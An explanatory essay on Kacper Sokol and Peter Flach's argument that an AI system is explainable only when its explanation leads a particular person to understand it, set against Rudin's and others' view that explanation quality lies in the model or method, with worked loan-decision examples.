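# Kacper Sokol's thesis that explainability is in the mind of the beholder

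## What explainable AI tries to do, and why its terms were in dispute

In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2021), the computer scientists Kacper Sokol and Peter Flach argued that an AI system is explainable only when its explanation leads a particular person to understand it. They held that making the system's workings visible is necessary for that but not enough.

Sokol and Flach's title means that whether an explanation succeeds depends on the person receiving it. They do not hold that its accuracy is a matter of opinion, and they criticise popular tools whose explanations misdescribe the system.

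Explainable AI, or XAI, tries to make the outputs of AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or are affected by their decisions. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers wrote explanation facilities for expert systems, which were programs that reasoned from rules. Interest revived as machine learning produced systems that even specialists struggled to understand. The American defence research agency DARPA then set up a programme to develop models that are easier to explain but predict just as well, and techniques that help people understand, trust and manage them.

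### A refused loan

A predictive model is a program that takes facts about a case and returns a prediction. In machine learning, an algorithm derives the rule for making predictions from records of past cases, rather than a person writing it by hand. Suppose a bank trains a model on the records of earlier borrowers and uses it to sort new applicants into good and bad credit risks. A woman who earns £30,000 a year applies. The model classes her as a bad risk, so the bank turns her down, and she asks why.

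Two obstacles may stand in her way. The bank may keep the model secret, or the model may be too complex for anyone to follow. Sokol and Flach take this distinction from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who prefers models that need no separate explanation. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a literature review for the DARPA programme, report a similar distinction and list loans among the decisions where secrecy keeps outsiders from finding biases. The bank could end the secrecy by publishing the model, but the model would still be too complex to follow. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* that the internal state of a modern system can consist of millions of interconnected variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form she can reason about.

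Either way, the model is a black box to her. It might not be one to the bank's engineers, so Sokol and Flach prefer to speak of "shades of black-boxiness" rather than call systems simply open or closed.

The bank might answer her with feature importance scores. A feature is one of the model's inputs, such as income or savings, and its score measures how much it counts in one prediction or across all of them. The arithmetic is easy to follow for very simple models. In *Defining Explainability*, a set of teaching slides, Sokol works through a model that starts every case at 0.2 and adds four inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight. In his example the products are 0.1, 0.7, −0.1 and −0.3, so the total is 0.6. If that were a credit score, the applicant could see which input raised her score most and which lowered it most.

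A counterfactual explanation would tell her what would have had to be different for the model to decide otherwise. In the usual example, from Wachter and colleagues, the applicant earned £30,000 and would have got the loan if she had earned £45,000. Their definition holds all the other inputs constant, and the ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible. They grant that the smallest change is not always the most helpful one to hear about, since she may be unable to make it. Sokol and Flach give the example of telling someone that they would have got the loan if they were ten years younger. Such a counterfactual also describes only the model, so it is not evidence that a higher income makes people repay.

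If the model is a decision tree, the bank could also show her a drawing of the whole model. A decision tree is a branching chart of questions. The reader starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each answer until it ends in a verdict, at a point called a leaf. The first question in the bank's tree might be whether the applicant earns at least £45,000, in which case she gets the loan. The next question, for anyone who earns less, might be about savings, and the bank would refuse applicants with less than £10,000. She can trace her own path to the refusal. She can also see that £10,000 in savings would have got her the loan, which the counterfactual about income left out.

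All of these answers can be accurate, but they are useful to her in different ways. The importance scores rank the inputs but don't show how much any of them would have to change. The counterfactual gives her a figure to aim for but leaves out the savings. The drawing shows everything, but it is useful only if the tree is small and the reader knows how to follow it.

When the bank explains a decision with the same model that made it, as with the tree, researchers call this ante-hoc interpretability. If the bank already runs a model that nobody can read, it needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate procedure produces afterwards. Sokol and Flach (2019), in *Explainability Fact Sheets*, distinguish the two by whether the same model both predicts and explains. Post-hoc methods often build a surrogate, a simple model fitted to imitate the complex one, so that people can read the simple one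 instead. Because a surrogate can misrepresent the complex model, the concern is fidelity, meaning how truthfully the explanation reflects what the model does.

Two post-hoc tools, LIME and SHAP, come up often in this literature. In *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced LIME, which explains a single prediction by fitting a readable model to the black box's behaviour on similar cases. SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), gives each feature an importance value for a particular prediction. Much of the tools' appeal is that they work with any kind of model, but their output can be hard to interpret correctly. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes attaching plain-language notes on what a user may and may not conclude from the output. It gives two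 examples, one for a SHAP explanation in medical diagnosis and one for a counterfactual about a loan.

### Seventeen terms and no agreed meaning

In 2021 the field had no agreed way to decide which of these answers would make the bank's model explainable. Sokol and Flach collected about seventeen terms that researchers often used interchangeably, including transparency, interpretability, intelligibility, comprehensibility, explicability, observability and simulatability. Some researchers listed the terms without defining them, some copied dictionary definitions, and others assumed that people know explainability when they see it.

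Other definitions were circular. The list includes "something is explainable when we can interpret it" and "interpretable systems are explainable if their operations can be understood by humans". Together, these define explainability in terms of interpretation and interpretability in terms of explainability. Neither examines "understood", the only informative word in them and the one on which Sokol and Flach would build their own definition.

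Authors used the same word for opposite things. Some used "transparency" for models with a readable structure and "interpretability" for post-hoc methods, whereas Rudin reserves "interpretability" for models that supply their own explanations, which excludes post-hoc methods. If a bank promised its customers an interpretable model and then ran LIME on a black box, it would meet the first definition but not Rudin's.

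The vague aims also made it unclear how to test methods. Sokol and Flach wrote that researchers were rapidly producing methods for a problem that everyone acknowledged but that remained under-specified, and were judging success by ad hoc measures. By contrast, two groups can compute predictive accuracy on the same data and compare their results.

Later work supports the complaint. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 people from industry and academia; seven thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable, and the rest did not. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds the terminology inconsistent. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, made the broadest count. They had a language model answer 20 fixed questions about each of 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences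 in 2023 and 2024. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, but only 11% contained any formal definition of what the explanations were supposed to achieve. These percentages are rough, because the model agreed with the researchers 88% of the time in a check of only 25 answers, but the gap is wide enough to remain even with considerable error.

### The turn towards the recipient

Tim Miller, then at the University of Melbourne, had a different complaint, which was that researchers were explaining things to themselves. In *Explainable AI*, Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) borrowed a phrase from Alan Cooper's book about badly designed software, which calls programmers who design for themselves "inmates running the asylum". They argued that the experts who understand a model best are poor judges of what will help somebody who does not understand it.

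Their evidence, which they admitted was thin, came from a quick scan of the reading list for a 2017 workshop. Of the 17 papers they judged to be on topic, one derived its algorithm from findings in social science. Fourteen had something to evaluate, and four of those evaluated it using data from human behaviour. Miller's own review, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), was more substantial. It surveyed over 250 publications on how people explain things to one another, mostly from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and two of its findings did much to redirect the field.

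People want contrastive explanations. Somebody who asks why an event happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of some other event, which Miller calls the foil. Miller and colleagues give the example of a man who opens a window. "Because he was hot" does not help a questioner who wonders why he did not turn on the air conditioning, since heat would explain that too.

The refused applicant may likewise have either of two questions in mind. If she wants to know why the bank refused her rather than accepting her, her income is a good answer. But if a colleague on the same salary got a loan, and she wants to know why the bank treated them differently, the answer is the colleague's savings. The model is the same and "you earn less than £45,000" is true whichever question she asks, but it answers only the first. Contrast can also make the explainer's job easier, because it need only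 account for the difference between the two cases.

Miller's other finding is that explaining is social. One party, whom Miller calls the explainer, transfers knowledge to another, the explainee, in something like a conversation, and fits the explanation to what they believe the explainee already believes. In XAI the explainer is usually an algorithm or tool, and the explainee is the person who receives its output. People in a conversation are expected to say what they believe, say no more than necessary, and stay relevant. The explainee can also ask further questions, but most tools of the time gave one explanation and didn't take follow-up questions.

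According to Miller and colleagues, the probability that a cited cause is true is not what matters most to people in an explanation, and they disproportionately favour simple explanations over likelier ones. A tool that aimed only to satisfy its users could therefore satisfy them with a false explanation. This is a reason to aim for understanding, which an examiner can test, rather than satisfaction.

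More machine-learning researchers have since adopted the human-centred view. Moshkovitz, Rudin and their colleagues write that explainability is not a property of the model alone. Research practice has changed more slowly. Only 11% of the papers they surveyed included a user study, though they left out human-computer interaction conferences, where such studies are more common.

### The authors and their preprint

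Sokol and Flach came to the question as builders of explanation tools. Sokol received his doctorate from Bristol in March 2021 with a thesis on surrogate explainers, according to his University of Bristol profile, *Dr Kacper Sokol*. According to his ADM+S profile, *Kacper Sokol*, he then worked as a research fellow at an Australian centre that studies automated decision-making, with a post at RMIT University, before joining the Medical Data Science group at ETH Zurich. He is now a postdoctoral researcher at the Università della Svizzera italiana, according to his USI profile, *kacper sokol*, and keeps an honorary fellowship at Bristol. Flach was at Bristol when he wrote all the joint papers discussed here.

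Sokol and Flach presented *Explainability Fact Sheets* at a conference in Barcelona in January 2020. They proposed that every explanation method come with a sheet describing it under five headings: what data and models it works with, how people use it, how comprehensible its output is, how safe it is (an explanation can leak information about the model or its training data), and how its makers validated it. As an example, they filled in a sheet for LIME. The scheme already covers the explainee's background knowledge, and the paper notes that doctors need a different explanation of a diagnosis than patients and their families do.

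The other paper from that year, Sokol and Flach's *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2020), describes Glass-Box, a voice-operated device that answered questions about loan decisions. Sokol and Flach trained a decision tree on a public set of German credit records. Visitors picked one of ten fictional applicants from printed cards and could ask "Why?", to which Glass-Box replied with the shortest counterfactual it could find. It searched the leaves of the tree for one with the opposite decision that required the fewest changes to the applicant's details. Visitors could then exclude a feature from the counterfactual, require one, or ask their own "What if?" questions. Sokol and Flach could also have drawn the tree or computed importance scores from it, but the prototype visitors used offered only counterfactuals.

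The pair demonstrated Glass-Box to researchers at an AI conference in 2018 and to the public, including school pupils, at a local festival. They drew their design lessons from feedback at these events and ran no controlled comparison, so the claim in that paper's title is based on argument and on experience with one device.

*Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder* followed as a preprint in December 2021, and a revised version appeared in September 2022. It is a conceptual review with no experiments, in which Sokol and Flach sort and criticise other people's definitions, propose their own and trace its consequences. According to a statement at the end, Sokol conceived the work, carried out the investigation and wrote the first draft, while Flach supervised and helped edit, so the thesis is chiefly Sokol's. No journal version seems to have come out. The computer science bibliography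 dblp lists only the preprint, and Sokol cites the preprint in his own slides.

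## Sokol and Flach's definition: understanding reached by a particular person

Sokol and Flach define explainability as "insights that lead to understanding", and they put the conditions for it into a formula:

Explainability = Reasoning(Transparency | Background Knowledge)

The vertical bar means "given", as in probability theory, and a brace under the right-hand side is labelled "understanding". The formula lists what has to be in place before a person understands a model, but it can't be used to calculate anything.

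In the case of the refused loan, transparency is whatever the applicant can see of the bank's model. Sokol describes it in his slides as insight "of arbitrary complexity", so a drawing of an enormous decision tree is as transparent as a drawing of a tiny one. The applicant's background knowledge includes what savings are and how to read a branching chart. She reasons by following the branches and working out that £10,000 in savings would have got her the loan. She has nothing to reason about if the bank hides the tree, and the drawing means little to her if she has never learned to read such a chart. If the tree is too big to work through, she can't do the reasoning, however well she reads charts.

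Sokol and Flach allow either the explainer or the explainee to do the reasoning, so a program could search the tree and give her the figure of £10,000. In *(Un)reasonable Allure of Ante-hoc Interpretability for High-stakes Domains*, Sokol and Vogt (2023) add a hybrid case, in which an algorithm plots how the prediction changes as one input varies and the reader interprets the curve.

The formula assumes that what the explainee knows matches the form in which she sees the model's workings, but often it doesn't. An image classifier works on the values of single pixels, and people don't think about pictures that way, so the explainer has to translate the pixels into something familiar, such as patches of the picture. Translation isn't always possible. Sokol and Vogt give the example of a short linear model whose inputs are embeddings, which are numbers with no everyday meaning that another model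 has computed. The explainee can see every weight, but no form of reasoning helps her much in understanding the model.

The preprint's second version gives more weight to circumstances. In the first abstract, people come to understand by interpreting transparent insights under certain background knowledge. The revised abstract adds a specific context for those insights and refers to understanding in a selected group of explainees. Sokol and Vogt replace "Background Knowledge" in the formula with "Context", which includes the explainee's knowledge and the situation in which people use the model.

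An engineer at a bank might debug its loan model in the morning and have the model refuse her own loan application in the afternoon. She knows the same things both times but needs different explanations, and "background knowledge" is a poor name for that difference. Still, this is mostly a point about wording, since Sokol already counts the application area and the audience as background knowledge in his slides.

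### Properties, roles and actions

Sokol and Flach use the definition to sort the rival terms. They class six, from observability to interpretability, as properties that enable a system to convey information. That information can play the role of evidence, a reason or a justification. The actions people can then take are to reason about the system's behaviour, interpret it or comprehend it, and these may lead them to understand it.

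Transparency and interpretability are therefore both properties, and neither guarantees that anyone will understand. Sokol and Flach define only explainability in terms of understanding. In their example, anyone can watch an object fall from a table, but how well they understand what they see depends on how much physics they know.

Sokol and Flach do not always keep these terms separate. In their conclusion, they write that deep or wide trees "lack interpretability" and that suitable reasoning can restore it. Reasoning about a tree could not restore a property of the tree itself, so "interpretability" here seems to mean what they elsewhere call explainability.

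### Why opacity comes in degrees

Because the formula includes background knowledge, a model can be explainable to one person and not to another. Sokol and Flach therefore speak of shades of black-boxiness. Where a model falls between open and opaque depends on how much the observer understands, which varies with what they know and how much they can take in.

The linear model that came to 0.6 in Sokol's slides is 0.2 + 0.25x₁ + 0.7x₄ − 0.2x₅ − 0.9x₇, with x₁ = 0.4, x₄ = 1, x₅ = 1/2 and x₇ = 1/3. The model is transparent because anyone can check the total by hand, but it is easy to misread. Although x₇ has the largest weight, it lowers this prediction by only 0.3, while x₄ raises it by 0.7.

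Sokol and Flach say a reader has to know, among other things, what the weights mean, why the features need a common scale, and what happens when features are correlated. Suppose x₁ is income in units of £100,000, so 0.4 stands for £40,000. If the bank recorded income in pounds instead, the weight would shrink from 0.25 to 0.0000025. The predictions would stay the same, but a reader who compared the raw weights would conclude that income hardly matters.

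Correlation between features causes a subtler mistake. Suppose two features always had the same value, and the model gave them weights of 0.25 and 0.7. A model with weights of 0.95 and 0 would make identical predictions, but someone reading its weights might conclude that the second feature was irrelevant. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but the more correlated they are, the less a single weight means by itself.

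Decision trees become harder to understand as they grow. In a tree of depth 3, nobody faces more than three questions. If every question has two answers, that tree has at most 2³ = 8 leaves, while a tree of depth 10 can have 2¹⁰ = 1,024. The bank can draw both in full, so both are transparent, but a reader can take in eight verdicts and the conditions for each, not 1,024.

She can still trace her own path through the deep tree, which takes ten questions at most. But she can't easily find how she might have reached a different leaf, because she might have to compare her details with the conditions for a thousand others. Sokol and Flach give that job to an algorithm. It can look for two neighbouring leaves that share a parent, the last question before both verdicts. Applicants who reach either leaf took the same branches up to that question, so if the verdicts differ, the last question alone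 accounts for the difference. The algorithm can then report, for instance, that she would have got the loan with £2,000 more in savings.

That statement is true of the tree, since the algorithm derived it from the tree's structure. But it answers one question about one applicant, and as Sokol and Vogt point out, a counterfactual gives a partial view that does not generalise to other cases. Sokol and Flach overstate the result when they speak of restoring the explainability of a deep tree, because the bank has explained only one decision to her and the tree as a whole is as unwieldy as before.

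### Why understanding and not just knowledge

The applicant now knows a fact about the model, but that is not enough to understand it. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, illustrates the difference with a man who has often heard that greenhouse gases are warming the earth. He knows why the planet is warming but doesn't understand why, because he can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped or if a volcano erupted on the scale of Krakatoa. The applicant is in the same position if she can repeat that she needed £2,000 more but doesn't know whether the same would apply to her sister, who earns twice as much.

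Sokol and Flach take a similar distinction from research on mental models, which are people's internal representations of how things work. In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) separate functional models, which are enough to use something, from structural models, which include how and why it works. In Sokol and Flach's example, a person with a functional model of a lamp knows that flipping the switch lights the bulb, while a person with a structural model knows that the switch closes a circuit and current heats the filament, and can apply this to other circuits.

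Sokol and Flach liken functional understanding to the Chinese Room, a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese symbols. People outside pass him questions in Chinese, and by following the rules he answers so well that they think he knows the language. Searle used this to argue that running the right program isn't enough for a computer to understand. Sokol and Flach apply the argument to people who work through a model by hand. An applicant who follows the branches of a decision tree to a leaf will reproduce the model's verdict every time, but she may still not understand why the model gives those verdicts.

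People are also poor judges of whether they understand something. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil demonstrated this. Participants rated how well they understood how 48 items, such as zips and can openers, work, using a seven-point scale. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again, lower than before. Participants overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Psychologists call this overestimation of how well we understand mechanisms the illusion of explanatory depth.

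One possible cause is that people mistake a functional model for a structural one. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they swap a hard question about mechanism for an easier one about use. For example, someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to pair it with a phone, not how it uses radio waves. Another possible cause, according to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, is that people believe they already know whatever a search engine or an AI can readily supply. If so, an explanation tool that is always available could itself make people overconfident.

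### Examining the explainee

If people misjudge their own understanding, asking them whether an explanation helped isn't enough to show that it did. Sokol and Flach propose questioning dialogues in which, for example, a machine questions the explainee about what it has just explained. They compare this to schools using exams to judge both pupils and teaching, and concede that standardised tests have critics.

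Testing someone's understanding of a model is in one respect easier than testing it in most school subjects, because the examiner can invent a new applicant, ask the explainee what the model would decide, and run the model to get the right answer. The applicant has to be new because a question about the original case would test only memory.

The man in the Chinese Room would pass this exam. An explainee who has kept the drawing of the tree can answer every such question by following the branches, which Sokol and Flach do not accept as understanding. The examiner would have to ask for more, perhaps by taking the drawing away and asking the explainee to describe in general terms which applicants the model tends to reject.

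An exam also needs a syllabus and a pass mark, and it is unclear who should set them. The applicant may want a single figure, whereas a regulator checking for discrimination needs to know how the model treats whole groups of people. By Sokol and Flach's definition, the model is not explainable to somebody who fails, but the bank can't tell from her result whether to rewrite the explanation or teach her to read charts. Sokol and Flach leave the metrics to future work, so questioning dialogues are still only a proposal. Even a rough version might help, because people tend to discover how little they know about something when they have to explain it.

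### Explanation as a two-way process

Fitting an explanation to someone's background knowledge requires finding out what they know, and Sokol and Flach admit that this knowledge is hard to extract or model. People get around this difficulty through the kind of conversation Miller described, helped by the knowledge they already share.

Sokol and Flach want software to work in the same way, and they borrow some rules from research on tools that let users correct a model's mistakes. The exchange should go on in rounds until the explainee reaches a satisfactory conclusion. The explainer should act on her feedback or tell her why it can't. She should be able to take back a request, and the explanation should change in small steps so she can tell which request led to each change. This is demanding for the explainee, who has to be "a savvy interrogator". The people with the most to gain from such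 a conversation know the least about models, so they are the least likely to know what to ask.

In *Mind the Gap! Bridging Explainable Artificial Intelligence and Human Understanding*, Keenan and Sokol (2023) look for a theory of these exchanges in the work of the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann held that a listener observes what somebody has said and makes her own information out of it, and he denied that information can pass directly from one party to another.

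Luhmann divided communication into information, utterance and understanding, and Keenan and Sokol find a counterpart for each in explainable AI. Information is what the explainer selects from the model's workings, such as the £45,000 income threshold. Utterance is the form in which the explainer presents it, perhaps a sentence or a chart. Understanding is the sense the explainee makes of it. A tool can supply the first two, but the explainee has to understand for herself, so Keenan and Sokol regard her as a partner in the communication.

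On this account, no decision has only one true explanation, so a tool has to choose among accurate ones. In the loan example, one answer concerned income and another savings. False explanations are still unacceptable, and Keenan and Sokol criticise post-hoc methods whose plausible output may be incorrect.

Keenan and Sokol's theory fits poorly with the title of the earlier preprint, because they call for a shift "from minds to systems". How a doctor interprets a prediction depends on her hospital's protocols as well as her own thinking. Doctors rely on blood tests without examining the machine because manufacturers, certifiers and technicians guarantee the results. The theory describes realistically how institutions come to accept information, but accepting a result with confidence is a lower standard than understanding it. A hospital could meet the lower standard with certificates and no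 explanation. Keenan and Sokol call the theory highly abstract, and they do not test whether explanations based on it work any better.

### Beauty and the underground map

The preprint's title adapts the saying that beauty is in the eye of the beholder, and Sokol and Flach also compare explainability with beauty in the text. On this comparison, the recipient judges whether an explanation succeeds, so nobody can certify a model as explainable without asking who will receive the explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) defends a similar view in philosophical terms. It is a pragmatic theory of explanation that allows a correct answer to be a bad one for a particular audience, since non-pragmatic theories don't take the audience into account.

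The comparison with beauty is limited because people can wrongly think they understand something, as Rozenblit and Keil showed with objects like can openers, whereas somebody who finds a painting beautiful can hardly be mistaken about it. An explanation also has to be true to the model. Suppose LIME's output showed that the applicant's age had counted against her, when the bank's model never used age. She might follow the explanation perfectly, but she would have understood LIME's surrogate and not the bank's model. The formula has no separate term for fidelity, unless "transparency" already implies it, but Sokol and Flach treat low fidelity as a serious fault in its own right.

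An explanation can be true to a model without showing everything in it. Sokol and Flach, citing Páez, give the example of an underground map. The map changes the distances between stations and the course of the tunnels, but it has to get the lines, stations and intersections right. In the terms used by Kulesza and colleagues, it is not fully complete, because it leaves things out, and not fully sound, because some of what it shows is false. Passengers accept both because they mainly want to know where to change trains.

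Páez concludes that understanding need not rest entirely on truths. An engineer can use Newtonian physics to understand why a bridge collapsed, although the theory is strictly false. It is true enough for bridges, and the map is true enough for changing trains. But a passenger who uses the same map to decide whether to walk between two stations may find the distance longer than it looks. For this reason Páez wants simplified models of a black box to be as faithful as possible, with their limitations fully disclosed. Whether a distortion is harmless depends on what the explainee wants to do, but anyone with access to the model can check whether the distortion is there.

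## The opposing view: the quality of an explanation lies in the model or the method

If anyone with access to a model can check an explanation against it, the person who receives the explanation may seem irrelevant. Several researchers take roughly that view. They would judge the bank by how it built its model, or by whether its explanation matches the model, and treat the applicant's understanding as a separate matter.

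### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, considers a rule that would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. For Rudin, interpretability usually means constraints on the model's form that come from the subject matter. A lender might require that the predicted risk never rises as income rises. Another common constraint is sparsity, the use of few variables, because people can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

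Her main argument against post-hoc explanation is that "Explanations must be wrong." She is referring to explanations that come from a second model built to imitate the black box. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, and any other imitation is wrong somewhere. If it agrees with the black box 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time, and the applicant can't tell whether her case is in that 10%.

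Even close agreement wouldn't show that the two models work the same way. COMPAS is a proprietary score that American courts use to predict whether somebody will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that the simple model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of doing the same. Rudin objects that age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so an imitation can use race to reproduce the scores of a model that doesn't use it.

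She would replace COMPAS with something like the three-rule list that an algorithm called CORELS derived from data. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On records from Broward County in Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses over 130 factors. Using so many factors also makes mistakes more likely. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being mistyped, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error.

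Rudin expects readable models to exist in many other fields. A finite dataset usually permits many different models of nearly equal accuracy, and if that set of models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it doesn't prove that one exists. Sokol and Flach accept her case for data in tables but doubt that it extends to images and sound, where neural networks perform better. Räz (2024) also points out in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back* that a readable model that predicts worse is easier to describe correctly but describes the world less well.

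### Sokol and Vogt's reply

Sokol and Vogt agree with Rudin that explanations built on top of a black box aren't guaranteed to be true and don't suit medicine. They first object that her definition assumes an expert observer. Engineers and specialists choose the constraints and can tell whether the model obeys them, but a patient may learn nothing from the result.

This objection is fair to Rudin as Sokol and Flach quote her, but less fair to what she wrote. They quote her as calling a model interpretable if it "obeys structural knowledge of the domain", but leave out the alternative in the same sentence, that the model is "useful to someone". In slides from 2021 with the same title, Rudin describes constraints that make a model's "computations easier to understand". She therefore cares about understanding too, but wants designers to provide for it when they build the model, before any particular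 person asks a question.

Sokol and Vogt's other objection is stronger. They argue that the source of the information in an explanation matters, not when the explanation is produced. Endogenous information comes directly from the model and uses the model's own features. Exogenous information comes from a separate model, such as a surrogate, or from a different representation of the data. An algorithm that compares neighbouring leaves of the bank's decision tree works after the fact, but its output is true of the tree. Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong applies to imitations of a whole model, so it doesn't apply to a true statement about part of one.

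A true statement can still give the applicant very little information, and Rudin also makes this complaint. She shows two saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image a network uses. One is meant to explain why the image might show a Siberian husky and the other why it might show a flute, but they look essentially the same.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) formalize a similar complaint in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*. They start with every function the model might be, given what the applicant already knows about it, and keep those that agree with its prediction for her. Then they discard any that would have produced a different explanation. The explanation is informative only if this last step reduces the complexity of the set, which is roughly how well its functions can fit random labels.

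Counterfactuals fail this test if all she knows is that the model is a differentiable function, meaning one without jumps or corners. Even if she learns that the model would accept her at £45,000, such a function could still refuse her at £46,000. Counterfactuals become informative once she also knows a limit on how fast the model's score can change. So Sokol and Vogt are right that a post-hoc explanation can be truthful, but it may be of little use without some further fact about the model.

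Sokol and Flach's conclusion is closer to Rudin's than their title suggests. They write that the kind of interpretability Rudin advocates is best suited to high-stakes domains such as healthcare, but that it may still fail if designers ignore the audience.

### Correctness without people

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two qualities that researchers often confuse. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning, and is close to what Sokol and Flach call fidelity. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be worse than none, for example when a judge reads one to understand why a model predicts that a defendant will reoffend.

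Jacovi and Goldberg want to keep human judgement out of tests of faithfulness. People can't judge whether an explanation matches the model, because if they understood the model they wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that an explanation helps people do their work doesn't establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights words in a text to explain a model's answer. It highlights random meaningful words when the answer is right and random punctuation when the answer is wrong. Users would soon do better with the tool, since sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, even though every explanation would be false.

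Some tests of an explanation's faithfulness don't rely on human judgment. In an erasure test, the researcher deletes the words the explanation ranks highest and checks whether the model's decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg would apply the same tests to models said to be interpretable by design, because "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They don't expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, since an approximation always loses something, so they ask for degrees of faithfulness instead.

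Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, argue that even faithfulness is not enough. In their simplest example, a model has two inputs. The first is the target minus some noise, and the second is the noise itself, which is unrelated to the target. If the target is 1 and the noise is 3, the first input is −2, and a model that adds the inputs gets −2 + 3 = 1. The noise cancels out, so the model always recovers the target exactly.

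The model gives both inputs a weight of 1, so an importance score based on the weights ranks the noise as highly as the other input. An erasure test would confirm the ranking, because the predictions get worse without the noise. But it would be wrong to conclude that the noise helps determine the target. Haufe and colleagues call such an input a suppressor. For example, if a disease affects blood pressure but has nothing to do with age, a model may still need a patient's age to adjust for what blood pressure is normal for them.

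They therefore propose a formal criterion that a method should assign importance only to features statistically associated with the target. LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can all violate it. So can the ordinary reading of a linear model's weights, so the simplicity of Rudin's preferred models doesn't prevent the problem.

Human approval would not reliably expose these errors. Haufe and colleagues note that an expert may reject a correct explanation because it relies on a pattern nobody has discovered yet, or may come to believe an incorrect one. They also count Sokol and Flach's fact sheets among the schemes too abstract to help practitioners choose the right method for a given situation.

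But Haufe and colleagues' criterion doesn't suit every purpose. An engineer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know that the model uses the noise. They accept this. The first of their six steps for developing a method is to find out what information its users need, and they expect different needs to lead to different definitions of correctness. They add that nobody can formally prove that a definition captures what the users meant.

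The following reply is an inference from Sokol and Flach's definition, not something they wrote. A formal criterion can show that an answer is correct only after somebody has chosen the question, and that choice depends on what people want to know. The reply is limited because a regulator can choose the question for every applicant at once, without knowing what any of them understands.

### When tests of faithfulness disagree

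In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that three well-known tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test, sufficiency, measures whether the features named in an explanation are enough to support the prediction, and another, comprehensiveness, measures whether the prediction fails without them. If correctness did not depend on people at all, these tests ought to agree.

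A made-up loan model illustrates the conflict. It gives a score of 0.9 to anyone who has both a high income and a steady job, or both large savings and a house, and 0.1 to everyone else. One applicant has all four, and there are two competing explanations for her 0.9.

| Features named in the explanation | Score with only these features | Score without these features |
|---|---|---|
| Income and job | 0.9 | 0.9 |
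| Income and savings | 0.1 | 0.1 |

"Income and job" does better on sufficiency, because those two features alone would have given her the score. "Income and savings" does better on comprehensiveness, because removing them breaks both routes to a high score. Both results are correct, because sufficiency measures whether the features were enough for the score, while comprehensiveness measures whether the score depended on them. A bare list of features could mean either.

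Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement, but that some of its details must be settled by how the explanation will be used. They apply this to the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a method related to SHAP that takes the difference between the applicant's risk score and an approved applicant's score and divides it among the factors.

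Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally between the first two factors, so each gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists the missed payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would have lowered her score by 4, more than correcting either factor on the notice. If the bank had recorded her credit use wrongly, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

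The division is arithmetically correct, but it may not help people find errors and improve their applications, which is one purpose of the notice. This supports Sokol's view that context matters. It gives less support to his emphasis on the individual explainee, because the law sets this purpose and it is the same for every applicant. Once a lender has settled the details, there is a definite answer to whether a notice is faithful.

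### Can something be an explanation if nobody understands it?

Some philosophers define explanation without reference to understanding. In Carl Hempel's classic 1948 theory, an explanation is an argument that deduces an event from general laws and particular facts. An argument's validity doesn't depend on who reads it, just as a mathematical proof is still a proof when a student can't follow it. This fits how people talk, since we can say that the applicant didn't understand the bank's explanation. That would be an odd remark if an explanation had to be understood to count as one.

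The bank could easily meet something like Hempel's standard by printing the model's rule and the applicant's details, which together entail the refusal. But the standard is too permissive here, since every decision would count as explained, even if the model had millions of variables. Räz denies that a complete record of how a model reached its output is an explanation, because nobody could grasp it. He holds that an explanation must be both graspable and based on facts. These requirements are in tension, because making something graspable usually means simplifying it.

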